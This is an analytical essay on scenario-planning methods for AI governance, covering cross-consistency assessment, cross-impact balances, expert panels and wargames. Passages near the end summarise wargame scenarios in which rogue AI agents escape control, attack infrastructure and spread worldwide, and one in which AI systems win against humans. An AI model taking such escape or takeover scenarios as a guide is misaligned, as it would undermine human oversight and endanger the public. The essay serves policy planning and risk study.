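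Once a law requires companies to have frameworks, having one is no longer evidence of a company's attitude, though the framework's content may still be. SB 53 requires a developer to describe its thresholds but does not set them, so a cautious company and a careless one can both comply. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports compulsory transparency as a starting point for technology that changes faster than detailed rules can, and argues that it holds developers to their safety commitments. Compulsory transparency could also encourage developers to commit to less, because a company that can be fined for breaking a precise promise has a reason to write a vague one. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is probably too small to have much effect either way.

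Outside ratings suggest that the content of company rules varied considerably before the state laws took effect. CSIS cites a tracker that gave Anthropic a B− for how well it kept the Seoul commitments and gave the other leading developers a C or worse. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found in 2025 that only three of seven companies reported substantive tests for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. SaferAI, which rates how companies manage risk, gave the highest-scoring company 34%. Most of these companies worked under the same American law, so national law cannot explain the differences between them.

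The grades rely heavily on what companies publish, and this flaw will grow because SB 53 requires companies to publish more. Scores could improve in 2027 because developers disclosed what they were already doing, and a planner might mistake this for proof that law makes companies more careful. A better test would track specific practices, such as how often a developer delays a release after a bad result, and compare companies just above the $500 million revenue line with those just below it. However, so few companies train frontier models that even this comparison would provide only weak evidence.

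The two accounts probably describe different parts of the same policy. Law and company rules have both become stricter about publishing frameworks and reporting incidents. But no state has passed a law on when to hold back a dangerous model, so that decision still depends on company rules. This could change quickly if Congress gave a regulator the power to stop releases.

### When domestic control needs more than one score

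Splitting domestic control into federal law, state law and company rules would turn the eight futures in the original table into 32. Planners can rarely work through that many, and for most purposes they don't need to.

| Purpose of the scenario set | Federal and state law | Company rules |
|---|---|---|
| Testing an agreement with China | Separate | Note |
| Testing a preemption bill | Separate | Note |
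| Preparing for a dangerous model within two years | Note | Separate |
| Long-term planning for jobs or public services | Note | Note |

American states cannot make treaties, so a diplomat needs to know what the federal government itself can order and find out. California officials may share an incident report with the federal government but do not have to. A country with strict states and a passive federal government could regulate its developers fairly well and still be unable to keep a promise to China. In a set of scenarios about preemption, a combined score for state and federal regulation would hide the division of power that the scenarios are meant to test.

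For most other purposes, a single score works if it measures the duties developers face in practice, whichever government imposes them. It is also worth including a sentence in each scenario on where those duties come from, because control based on several state laws takes longer to undo than control based on one president's orders, which can disappear in a day.

Company self-governance should be its own variable when the law leaves a dangerous decision to the developer and that decision could change the outcome. Both conditions hold for releases and internal use in the United States in late 2026. A set of scenarios for the next two years could include, under the same laws, one future in which every leading developer holds back a model like Mythos and another in which one of them doesn't. As with countries, the axis should track the least careful developer able to build such a model.

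A scenario can cover companies in a note, rather than on an axis, once a regulator can inspect models, set the thresholds and stop a release, because companies then have much less discretion. A note is also enough if the state runs the leading project itself. In other scenarios, the company belongs on an axis if a change of chief executive would alter the story more than a change in the law.

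## Structured expert judgement: testing which combinations can occur

Experts can shorten a list of possible futures by judging which combinations of variables could occur. For example, if they rule out every future in which domestic regulation and international coordination diverge, a planner can put both on one axis without losing any of the remaining futures.

### How morphological analysis removes combinations

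The Swiss astronomer Fritz Zwicky founded morphological analysis, the method behind CFG's scenarios and the first British set. Each variable has a few possible states, and planners remove the combinations of states that could not occur. Nobody can examine thousands of combinations one by one, so planners examine pairs of states instead, in a procedure called cross-consistency assessment. Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, describes the steps:

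1. Take two variables and ask whether either directly limits the other. If not, skip them.
2. If so, take one state of each and ask whether the two states could exist together.
3. Record the answer and the reason for it, then move on to the next pair of states.
4. Once every pair has an answer, delete all combinations that contain an impossible pair.

This saves a lot of work, because the number of pairs grows much more slowly than the number of combinations. Nine variables with four states each have 262,144 combinations but only 576 pairs of states.

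Two states can conflict for logical, empirical or normative reasons. Ritchey's examples come from his work for governments, and the AI examples are additions.

| Conflict | Ritchey's example | Example from AI governance |
|---|---|---|
| Logical: the definitions contradict each other | Sweden builds bomb shelters only in its largest cities, and everyone gets the same quality of shelter | States cannot control their developers, and all states enforce a treaty on developers |
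| Empirical: experience suggests that the two cannot occur together | The hazard is an earthquake, and the strategy is to prevent it | The great powers are at war with each other and inspect each other's data centres |
| Normative: the two could occur together but should not | Rescue services get specialised equipment without the training to use it | The state leaves safety to companies, and the companies have loose rules |

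A future that involves a normative conflict can still occur. A ministry designing a policy can reasonably reject combinations it finds unacceptable, but if it removed them from a scenario set, it would lose the futures it most needs to prepare for.

Zwicky worked by hand and marked each pair as possible or impossible. Ritchey adds a middle grade for pairs that are possible but unlikely or far from ideal.

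### Thirty-six futures and 37 pairs

Take four variables from AI governance:

| Variable | States |
|---|---|
| Domestic control | Weak, strong |
| International coordination | None, allied, universal |
| Great-power rivalry | Hostile, managed, cooperative |
| Company self-governance | Loose, strict |

The four variables have 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 36 combinations of states. They form six pairs, which give 6 + 6 + 4 + 9 + 6 + 6 = 37 pairs of states to judge.

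If the experts decide that hostile powers could never join a universal agreement, they rule out 2 × 2 = 4 combinations, because domestic control and company self-governance can each take either of two states. That leaves 32. If they also decide that universal coordination is impossible with weak domestic control, they rule out six combinations, two of which were already excluded, so 28 remain.

To justify a merged axis, they would have to rule out far more. A single scale from weak to strong governance might have four steps:

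| Step | Domestic control | Coordination | Rivalry | Company self-governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weak | None | Hostile | Loose |
| 2 | Weak | Allied | Managed | Loose |
| 3 | Strong | Allied | Managed | Strict |
| 4 | Strong | Universal | Cooperative | Strict |

Of the 37 pairs, 16 appear in none of these four futures. Anyone who claims the scale covers every possible future has to explain why each of the 16 is impossible. One of them is weak domestic control with strict company rules, yet Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April 2026, when no law could have compelled it to.

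Experts can also rule out possible futures by counting one link twice. If rivalry affects company rules only by weakening domestic control, the experts should judge rivalry against domestic control, and domestic control against company rules, but skip rivalry against company rules. Ritchey warns that beginners often find conflicts between every pair of variables because they mistake indirect links for direct ones.

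Pairwise judgements can also miss conflicts among three conditions. Hostile powers might sign a universal treaty, and so might a state with weak domestic control. All three conditions together are less plausible, because a hostile rival would demand proof of compliance that a state with weak control could not give. A group that judges only pairs would keep this combination, so someone should review each surviving combination as a whole before any stories are written.

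### Treating a correlation as an impossibility

"Hostile with universal" looks like a safe pair to remove, since rivals distrust each other and universal agreements are hard to reach. But that is a reason to call the pair unlikely, not impossible. History gives examples for most of the nine pairs of rivalry and coordination:

| | Hostile | Managed | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Possible: nuclear weapons in the early 1950s | Possible: talks that fail | Possible: friendly states that see no need to agree |
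| Allied | Possible: Western export controls in the Cold War | Possible: Pax Silica | Possible but unlikely: allies have no rival to exclude |
| Universal | Possible but unlikely: the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Possible: the Biological Weapons Convention | Possible: the Chemical Weapons Convention |

Planners who removed the combination "hostile with universal" in 1960 would have had no scenario for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the superpowers negotiated during the Vietnam War. Removing it is much easier to defend if "hostile" means open war between the great powers.

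Suppose relations are hostile in 40% of futures, and a universal agreement exists in 10% of those. The two variables are then strongly related, but the combination still occurs in 4% of all futures. That is enough to justify including it as a scenario if it would change a government's plans.

According to Ritchey, when two variables both run from low to high, experts tend to find conflicts between opposite extremes. The pairs they still permit form a band along the diagonal, which is a single merged axis. Experts who mark every unlikely pair as impossible will therefore tend to produce a merged axis even if the two variables are only moderately correlated.

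Experts who use the middle grade properly may find that they can remove very little. Ritchey reports that most models keep between 1% and 10% of their combinations. Models of the distant future often keep many more, because experts can confidently exclude few developments. The AI example keeps 32 of 36 combinations even after the doubtful removal. The method can't rule out the mixed futures, but it also doesn't estimate how often they would occur, so it gives only weak support for separating the variables.

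### Scoring how variables push each other

Cross-impact balance analysis, which Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle of the University of Stuttgart introduced in 2006, uses more information about how variables are related. Experts score how strongly each state of one variable promotes or hinders each state of another, usually from −3 to +3. They score the two directions separately, since rivalry may affect coordination more than coordination affects rivalry. One of Weimer-Jehle's teaching examples, a fictional country called Somewhereland, has separate variables for type of government and foreign policy.

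The scores below are invented. Each column shows the effect on the state named at the top, and the opposite state gets the opposite score. For example, high rivalry adds 1 to strong control and subtracts 1 from weak control.

| Source of the influence | Strong control | High coordination | High rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong control | – | +1 | 0 |
| Weak control | – | −1 | 0 |
| High coordination | +2 | – | −1 |
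| Low coordination | 0 | – | +1 |
| High rivalry | +1 | −2 | – |
| Low rivalry | 0 | +1 | – |

To test a future, add up the scores that each state receives from the other variables. If zᵢ is the state of variable i, the total for state l of variable j is

θⱼ(l) = Σ C(zᵢ → l), summed over every variable i except j

where C is the score in the table. The future is consistent if no variable has another state with a higher total. Ties are allowed.

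A future with strong control, low coordination and high rivalry is consistent, because each variable is in the state that the others favour. Strong control scores 0 + 1 = 1, so weak control scores −1 and strong control wins. High coordination scores 1 − 2 = −1, so low coordination wins. High rivalry scores 0 + 1 = 1 and wins.

Software can test every combination in this way. The Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* describes the surviving combinations as equilibria whose parts support each other. In this example, which combinations survive depends heavily on one score, the effect of high rivalry on strong domestic control.

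| Score | Consistent futures |
|---|---|
| +1 | Strong control with high coordination and low rivalry; strong control with low coordination and high rivalry |
| 0 | Both of those, and weak control with low coordination and high rivalry |
| −1 | Strong control with high coordination and low rivalry; weak control with low coordination and high rivalry |

If the effect of rivalry on domestic control is scored −1, only the two ends of the merged axis remain. With a score of +1, a state-directed race replaces the "weak governance" end. The evidence on this effect is mixed, because rivalry strengthens control for national advantage but may weaken control for safety. Experts who scored "domestic control" without saying which kind they meant could get either result.

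No version in the table includes a treaty between hostile powers, since rivalry subtracts 2 from coordination. But if two outside causes were included, a shared danger that adds 2 to high coordination and a territorial dispute that adds 1 to high rivalry, then a future with strong control, high coordination and high rivalry would have totals of 3, 1 and 0, making it consistent. A combination may therefore fail the test only because the experts left out the variable that would sustain it.

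### A panel of simulated experts

Cross-impact balances take more work than cross-consistency assessment. The four variables with 36 combinations would need 74 scores, one in each direction for each of the 37 pairs. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) gave the work to a language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It played five experts from different fields, such as regulation or public behaviour, discussing Germany's energy transition up to 2050.

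The simulated experts chose 15 variables with three states each, which required 1,890 scores. They were told to argue and not to agree too quickly, but they had to reach a consensus on every item. They also recorded how confident they were. Ross and Ross then simulated the energy system 10,000 times, varying the scores more where confidence was low, to see which pathways would persist despite errors in the scores. Finally, the model played ten stakeholders, including industry, unions and households, who chose one pathway.

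The process takes days instead of months, according to Ross and Ross, and produces more than 250,000 words of transcripts where readers can look up the reason for a score. Human workshops seldom produce such a complete record.

The main weakness is that one model simulated all five experts. If the model is wrong about regulation, the error would probably affect all five, whereas five human experts would at least have learned from different careers. Ross and Ross suggest that a different model could simulate each expert, which would help only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. Ross and Ross report no comparison with a human panel, so the agreement among the simulated experts is not evidence that their scores are right. They also caution that a pathway can pass the consistency test and still make an incoherent story.

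For AI governance, a simulated panel could be more useful for finding the scores that matter than for setting them. It could try thousands of versions of the table and identify the few judgements that determine whether the table allows mixed futures. Human experts could then focus on those judgements.

### Morphological analysis applied to AI

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) applied morphological analysis to AI in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*. They described the future with 14 dimensions, such as how fast AI improves and who develops it first. Each dimension had three or four possible conditions, which gave more than 15 million combinations. They then asked experts to rate the likelihood of each condition and its impact on society and security. People in AI companies, universities, government and online AI safety forums returned 79 surveys on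 likelihood and 42 on impact.

Three of the dimensions concern governance. These are their average likelihood ratings out of 100:

| Dimension | Conditions and ratings |
|---|---|
| Race dynamics | Arms race 67, monopolies 63, isolation 49, cooperation 37 |
| International governance | Moderate 49, weak 44, strong 43 |
| Company safety standards | Moderate 54, strong 49, declining 39 |

International governance and rivalry are separate dimensions here. Domestic regulation is not a dimension, but parts of it appear under race dynamics. In the arms race, governments take control of research and use leading companies as part of their military power. Under monopolies, companies can grow beyond any government's control. A future in which an arms race leaves companies unregulated therefore does not clearly fit either description.

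The ratings cannot show how the dimensions are related, because respondents rated each condition by itself. Kilian and colleagues scored each pair of conditions by averaging the two ratings, so an arms race scores 55 with strong international governance and 55.5 with weak international governance, whether or not an arms race makes agreement harder.

Kilian and colleagues also looked for groups of conditions whose ratings were correlated, and found two. One contained an arms race, weak international governance and declining company standards. The other contained cooperation, strong international governance and strong company standards. These groups may reflect how harmful respondents considered each condition rather than which conditions would occur together, since impact ratings were 73 to 86 in the first group and 12 to 15 in the second. The correlations may therefore not support a merged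 axis.

The final step sorted the scored pairs into four clusters, from which the team wrote four scenarios. In one of them, Accelerating Change, blocs of countries compete for dominance while governance and safety standards improve. Kilian and colleagues call it one of the more plausible futures. This is only modest evidence for separating rivalry from governance, because the team itself chose the number of clusters and interpreted them. The ratings are also old, dating from 2022, when respondents thought advanced AI was most likely to arrive in 20 to 40 years.

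### A warning from 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, with 272 participants from 37 countries; 214 participants completed every round. They rated 24 risks from AI and judged who was most vulnerable to them and who was responsible for addressing them.

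Participants gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies added no new safeguards. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. For most risks, participants assigned the main responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to the governments, regulators and standards bodies that oversee them.

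Saeri and colleagues warn that these two groups are at risk of "weakening together rather than compensating for one another". Competition puts cautious developers at a disadvantage, which gives developers a reason to lobby for weaker laws or to offer self-regulation that may fail. Competition would then weaken both domestic control and company self-governance. The participants rated competition and failed governance as serious risks, with a 14–17% chance of catastrophe, but nobody asked them whether the two groups would weaken together, so that claim is an inference by Saeri and colleagues.

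If they are right, a future in which companies compensate for weak laws is less likely than if company rules and domestic control were unrelated. This supports combining the two in one axis. It is weaker evidence about great-power rivalry, because their category of "competitive dynamics" covers competition between companies as well as between states.

The team's reasoning supports the opposite conclusion about domestic and international rules. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a public summary of the study, notes that the world might still be at risk if one country regulates dangerous capabilities but others do not. The team therefore considers strong domestic control without international coordination both possible and dangerous.

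Participants rated each risk separately, so the data do not show which risks would occur together. The panel may also be more worried than most experts, since some participants nominated themselves and all were specialists in AI risk. About 79% of participants came from Europe or North America, so their ratings are poor evidence of how Chinese experts see rivalry.

A similar panel could estimate the missing correlations by answering two extra questions for each pair of variables. For example, it could estimate the chance of strong domestic control if rivalry is high, and the chance if rivalry is low. Suppose the answers were 35% and 65%, and high and low rivalry were equally likely. One variable would then be favourable and the other unfavourable in 35% of futures. In the bell-curve model used earlier, that corresponds to a correlation of cos(0.35π), or about 0.45. The result would still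 be opinion, but planners could debate an explicit number.

### How climate researchers kept the mixed cases

Climate researchers faced a similar choice when they designed the shared socioeconomic pathways, a set of five futures that many climate studies now use. They used two axes rather than ranking societies on one scale from well prepared for climate change to badly prepared. The axes are challenges to mitigation, meaning how hard it would be to cut emissions, and challenges to adaptation, meaning how hard it would be to cope with a changing climate.

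| Pathway | Challenges to mitigation | Challenges to adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| SSP1 | Low | Low |
| SSP2 | Medium | Medium |
| SSP3 | High | High |
| SSP4 | Low | High |
| SSP5 | High | Low |

A single axis would have kept SSP1 to SSP3 and left out the other two. SSP4 is an unequal world with good low-carbon technology, where poor people remain badly exposed to climate change. In SSP5, growth based on fossil fuels makes societies rich enough to adapt but drives up their emissions. SSP4 and SSP5 would need very different climate policies, even though a single scale might put both near the middle.

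While the pathways were still in development, researchers used cross-impact balances to test whether such worlds were coherent. They described society with 13 factors, including population, income and the quality of government, each of which could follow a low, medium or high trend, giving about 1.6 million combinations. Nineteen experts supplied the scores. Of the 1,000 most consistent combinations, 850 had matching challenges on both axes and 150 were mixed.

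The two kinds of challenge were clearly related, but mixed cases still made up two of the five pathways. The 15% depended on how the researchers weighted the factors, and other weights produced more mixed cases, so it should not be read as a probability. AI governance may also behave differently, since governments can sign or abandon an agreement much faster than a population can grow or become educated. The precedent does show that planners can treat two correlated variables separately without writing too many scenarios.

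### The price of more structure

A few governance variables require a manageable number of judgements. In the climate project, experts at a workshop could provide 108 scores in an hour or less. At that rate, one person would need about 40 minutes for the 74 scores in the AI example. Group discussion would take much longer, particularly if participants disagreed about what "universal coordination" meant. A team with little time could use cross-consistency assessment on domestic control, coordination and rivalry alone, which would leave 21 pairs to judge.

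The larger problem is that numbers can hide the experts' assumptions. A reader who sees "+1" cannot tell whether the expert was thinking of safety laws or export controls. Ritchey insists that groups write down their reasons during the assessment, because they will soon forget them. He also recommends an outside facilitator with no stake in the result. For AI, the reasons should include an example wherever possible, so that others can check whether the claim depends on one president or one technology.

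Cross-consistency assessment and cross-impact balances also leave the team to choose which few stories to write. Kilian and colleagues narrowed 15 million combinations to four stories, and the climate researchers narrowed 1.6 million to five. A team that picks only the most consistent futures may return to a best case and a worst case, because futures where every trend points the same way tend to score well. To avoid this, it can reserve places for mixed futures before it sees the scores, then use the scores to choose the most coherent ones.

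## Simulations with players instead of fixed axes

A team that can't decide which mixed futures to write about can run a simulation game, or tabletop exercise, in which participants play presidents, ministers and chief executives. The team doesn't have to fix the strength of governance beforehand. The players decide whether companies obey or evade the government and whether governments make deals or threaten each other, and an observer can score domestic control, coordination and rivalry afterwards.

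### How Intelligence Rising works

Intelligence Rising is a game about a race to build AI powerful enough to transform society. It began in 2018 as a free-form exercise, and its designers gave it firmer rules the next year. In a free-form game, a facilitator decides what follows from each move, while in a rigid game written rules determine the result, often using dice.

Four teams usually play, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). They represent governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, and a larger group can add another company. In each turn, teams choose how to spend limited resources and how to deal with each other. Facilitators judge the moves, and dice settle some of the uncertain results. A full game takes four to five hours. The designers also have an online version but find in-person games more instructive.

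The four teams, Washington, Beijing, OpenAI and DeepSeek, form six pairs that correspond closely to the parts of AI governance. Domestic control involves Washington's dealings with OpenAI and Beijing's with DeepSeek. Rivalry and coordination both arise between the two governments, and commercial competition or shared safety rules between the two companies. The last two pairs match each government with the other country's company, whose model it might steal or ban. Unlike in RAND's formal race model, a company can refuse, stall or bargain.

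### Races and agreements in 43 games

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. The games included races between companies, between state-backed companies, and between states. These races involve different amounts of domestic control, because two companies can race while their governments do little, but a state that races needs to direct its developers. If games tend to move from races between companies to races between states, control for national advantage rises along with rivalry, which is the opposite of what a merged axis assumes.

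Players often reached international agreements, but other players often put those agreements under strain. Cyberattacks and unexpected crises could also change the course of a game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that good outcomes almost always required coordination between players with strong reasons to compete, whether companies or states. Because agreements can come under strain after they are signed, it makes sense to score coordination at signing and again a turn or two later.

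The evidence comes from structured interviews with the game's three senior facilitators, not from scores recorded for every game. It can show that the facilitators often saw agreements come under strain, but not how the variables correlate. People also tend to remember dramatic games better than dull ones.

### RAND's exercises for American officials

In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, 10 to 16 participants play the most senior members of the US National Security Council, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. Nobody plays China, American allies or AI companies, which appear only in the briefings. The players spend two hours on a crisis set 12 to 18 months ahead, which gets worse or takes an unexpected turn halfway through. They recommend a course of action to the president but don't see how China would respond.

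*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. In the scenario, American intelligence reports that China will spend $200 billion to build AGI within 12 months. Then a leading US company announces that it has passed a threshold it considers AGI, and asks the government for support.

Players who worried mainly about falling behind wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's. Those who worried more about the danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Everyone had received the same news about the same rival, so the level of rivalry did not determine whether they wanted coordination. The formal race models would predict this split.

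On domestic policy, players often favoured investment in AI companies and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving developers access to classified data. Players also wanted a framework for the government to work with developers as the technology became more powerful. These measures would bring the state closer to the companies but would not necessarily require anyone to check the models for safety.

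The second scenario, Robot Insurgency, begins with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones and infrastructure that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of it. Nobody told the players who was responsible, and their policy towards China depended on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | Favoured policy towards China |
|---|---|
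| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and prepare to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Bring China into a broad coalition |
| A rogue AI agent | Cooperate quickly to lock down networks |

The players thought these policies were incompatible, because Washington could hardly mobilise around Taiwan while asking Beijing for close cooperation. A single technical finding could therefore determine whether the outcome was conflict or coordination, even though relations with China had been the same in every run before the attack.

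In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide. In all four runs, they considered cooperation with China vital and wanted a back channel to Beijing set up before any such crisis. They also asked for ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the emergency. This future combines coordination against one danger with continued rivalry. The scenario's design partly led to this result by making AI agents the culprits.

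The same players found American domestic control inadequate. They wanted to shut down infected machines but thought the government had little ability to do so, and they expected to need help from the companies, some of them foreign, that built and ran the machines. They also noted that most AI expertise is in private companies. Officials who agreed that the state needed more power disagreed about how it should get it, and in two runs a proposal to build shutdown switches into products raised concerns about security and civil rights.

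An AI disaster might also not lead to stricter rules for developers. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) ran the Viral Uplift scenario ten times with 119 participants. In it, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to get similar weapons. Players repeatedly considered whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them, and their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. A planner might expect one accident to strengthen both domestic control and international coordination, but governments may spend on disease detection instead.

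*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem as it appears to countries with few frontier developers. In the exercises, governments depended on whatever the developer chose to tell them. They needed international cooperation, but negotiations were too slow for the crisis. Domestic regulation and international coordination were both weak, but for different reasons, and the paper suggests a different remedy for each. Governments could use public funding and procurement as leverage over developers, and create international frameworks that can start working quickly.

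### A cautious America and a cautious China

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, runs an exercise that can last six hours or more. Players represent governments, developers and others, and one plays the AI systems. That player draws the AIs' goals from a range that includes harmful and harmless ones, so chance largely determines how dangerous the AIs are.

One of its games began with an unusually competent and worried US administration, which led an international agreement to pause AI development, and humans stayed in control. In another, China began as the competent and worried power, and considered both human extinction and American dominance of AI unacceptable. It failed to get a pause, and the AIs won.

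Bargaining power explains much of the difference. The United States had more computing power and was likely to win a race, so China would accept almost any American deal that gave it a share of the future. When China asked for the pause, it had little to offer the United States, which was ahead and did not fear an AI takeover. Even economic partners such as Brazil would not back China's proposal, because they were afraid to oppose Washington. A scale that averaged the two powers' caution would have given both games the same score.

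In the second game, China took safety seriously at home, but coordination failed and the race continued. The designers assigned each power its attitude, so the games are about what follows from a cautious government, not how a government becomes cautious. There was only one game of each kind, which is very little evidence. The second game started about nine months before AI became far more capable than people, which left China hardly any time to negotiate. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thought China could have pushed harder for a deal.

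### Results that come from the rules and the players

A game's rules can create a correlation that is then mistaken for a finding. Suppose an agreement in an invented game survives each turn on a die roll of 3 or more if relations are calm, but only on a 5 or 6 if they are hostile. After three turns, about 30% of agreements survive in calm games and 4% in hostile ones. The facilitators might conclude that rivalry destroys agreements, but the designer built that result into the rules. They could test whether the result depends on the survival rule by changing it and playing again.

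Exercises without dice also contain assumptions. RAND told its players that politics and diplomacy would be much as they are today unless the briefing mentioned a change. This assumption is sensible for a crisis a year away, but it rules out a gradual easing of tensions or a new kind of government. The team also adjusted the Robot Insurgency scenario slightly between runs, and its analysts decided from the notes which of the players' judgements had mattered most.

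The players were not typical decision-makers either. Current or former US officials filled 17 of the 50 places in the four Robot Insurgency runs. Analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the other 33, including 11 of the 12 in the third run. Two groups included former or serving leaders in roles they knew from experience. But Americans who imagine a Chinese response may share a wrong idea of Beijing, and if so, more games with similar players would repeat the mistake.

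AI can now play the absent rival in a simulation. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes an exercise in July 2026 in which members of two US House committees played Washington. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. The players at least faced an opponent that made its own moves. However, a record of attacks contains few examples of restraint, so an agent trained on it may predict how China hacks better than when it would make a deal.

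### Finding a path and measuring its odds

Defenders of these exercises reply that most of these complaints come from judging them as forecasts, when they are meant as rehearsals. Girven, one of the researchers behind RAND's exercises, describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness". *Rehearsing the Future* argues that playing both adversaries and allies uncovers blind spots. Smith and colleagues consider games most useful when nobody yet knows which factors matter or how they are related, which fairly describes AI governance.

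If players take a certain path in 5% of games, it has a 19% chance of appearing at least once in four games and an 89% chance in 43. Once it appears, a planner knows that the path exists and can ask whether it makes sense outside the game. A planner can conclude much less from a path's absence. Players could still take a path about half the time even if it never appears in four games, and nearly 7% of the time even if it never appears in 43. These figures assume that the games are independent, and they describe what players do, not what governments will do.

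The AI Futures game with a cautious China showed an easily overlooked way in which an attack that slows AI down could make rivalry worse. Conventional missiles destroyed data centres and, with them, much of the world's computing power. Each month of chip production in Taiwan then represented a larger share of what remained, so Taiwan became even more valuable to both powers. Elsewhere in the game, a power struggle at a US developer depended partly on who physically controlled the computers and wrote the instructions for its models, which a score for national regulation would not have shown.

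The defence works for anyone who uses games to collect possibilities, but it does not cover claims about what usually happens, such as the finding that good outcomes almost always need coordination. The strength of those claims depends on the number of games and the choice of players.

### Starting a game from a mixed future

Planners can combine the two methods by using axes to set a game's starting conditions in the opening briefing and letting the players decide what happens after that.

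| Starting position | What observers should watch |
|---|---|
| Strong control, no coordination, high rivalry | Whether governments use their power over developers to race or to keep a deal |
| Weak control, an incident channel, high rivalry | Whether companies report accidents, and whether governments then demand new powers |
| Strong control, no coordination, low rivalry | Whether clashing rules become common rules or trade disputes |

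The written scenario sets mostly leave out the last position. Designers can adapt an existing game instead of building a new one for each position. *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes how a group played the *AI 2027* exercise once unchanged to learn the mechanics, then ran it with a new opening scenario about animal welfare. Smith and colleagues are considering a similar change to Robot Insurgency that would let players quickly find out who was behind the attack. Comparing the new runs with the earlier ones could show whether better evidence leads to more cooperation with China.

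For each starting position, observers who did not write the rules should score the three variables after every turn and note whose decision changed them. A mixed future that lasts can be a scenario of its own, but one that collapses within a turn or two in nearly every run may belong in the scenario set as a stage in a longer story. The reason for a collapse also matters, because a mixed future that ends only when a reckless chief executive releases a model might last under a more careful chief executive.

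Comparing starting positions statistically takes more games than most teams have run. Suppose players reach an agreement in 30% of games from one position and 70% from another. A study would need about 24 games from each position, or 48 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Intelligence Rising ran fewer than that in nearly four years. RAND's two-hour format is much faster. Girven counts 52 runs in about a year, spread over nine scenarios, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* puts the total at hundreds. But the format would need separate teams for China and the companies before it could be used for this comparison. Intelligence Rising already has such teams, but its designers have tried to shorten the game without success.
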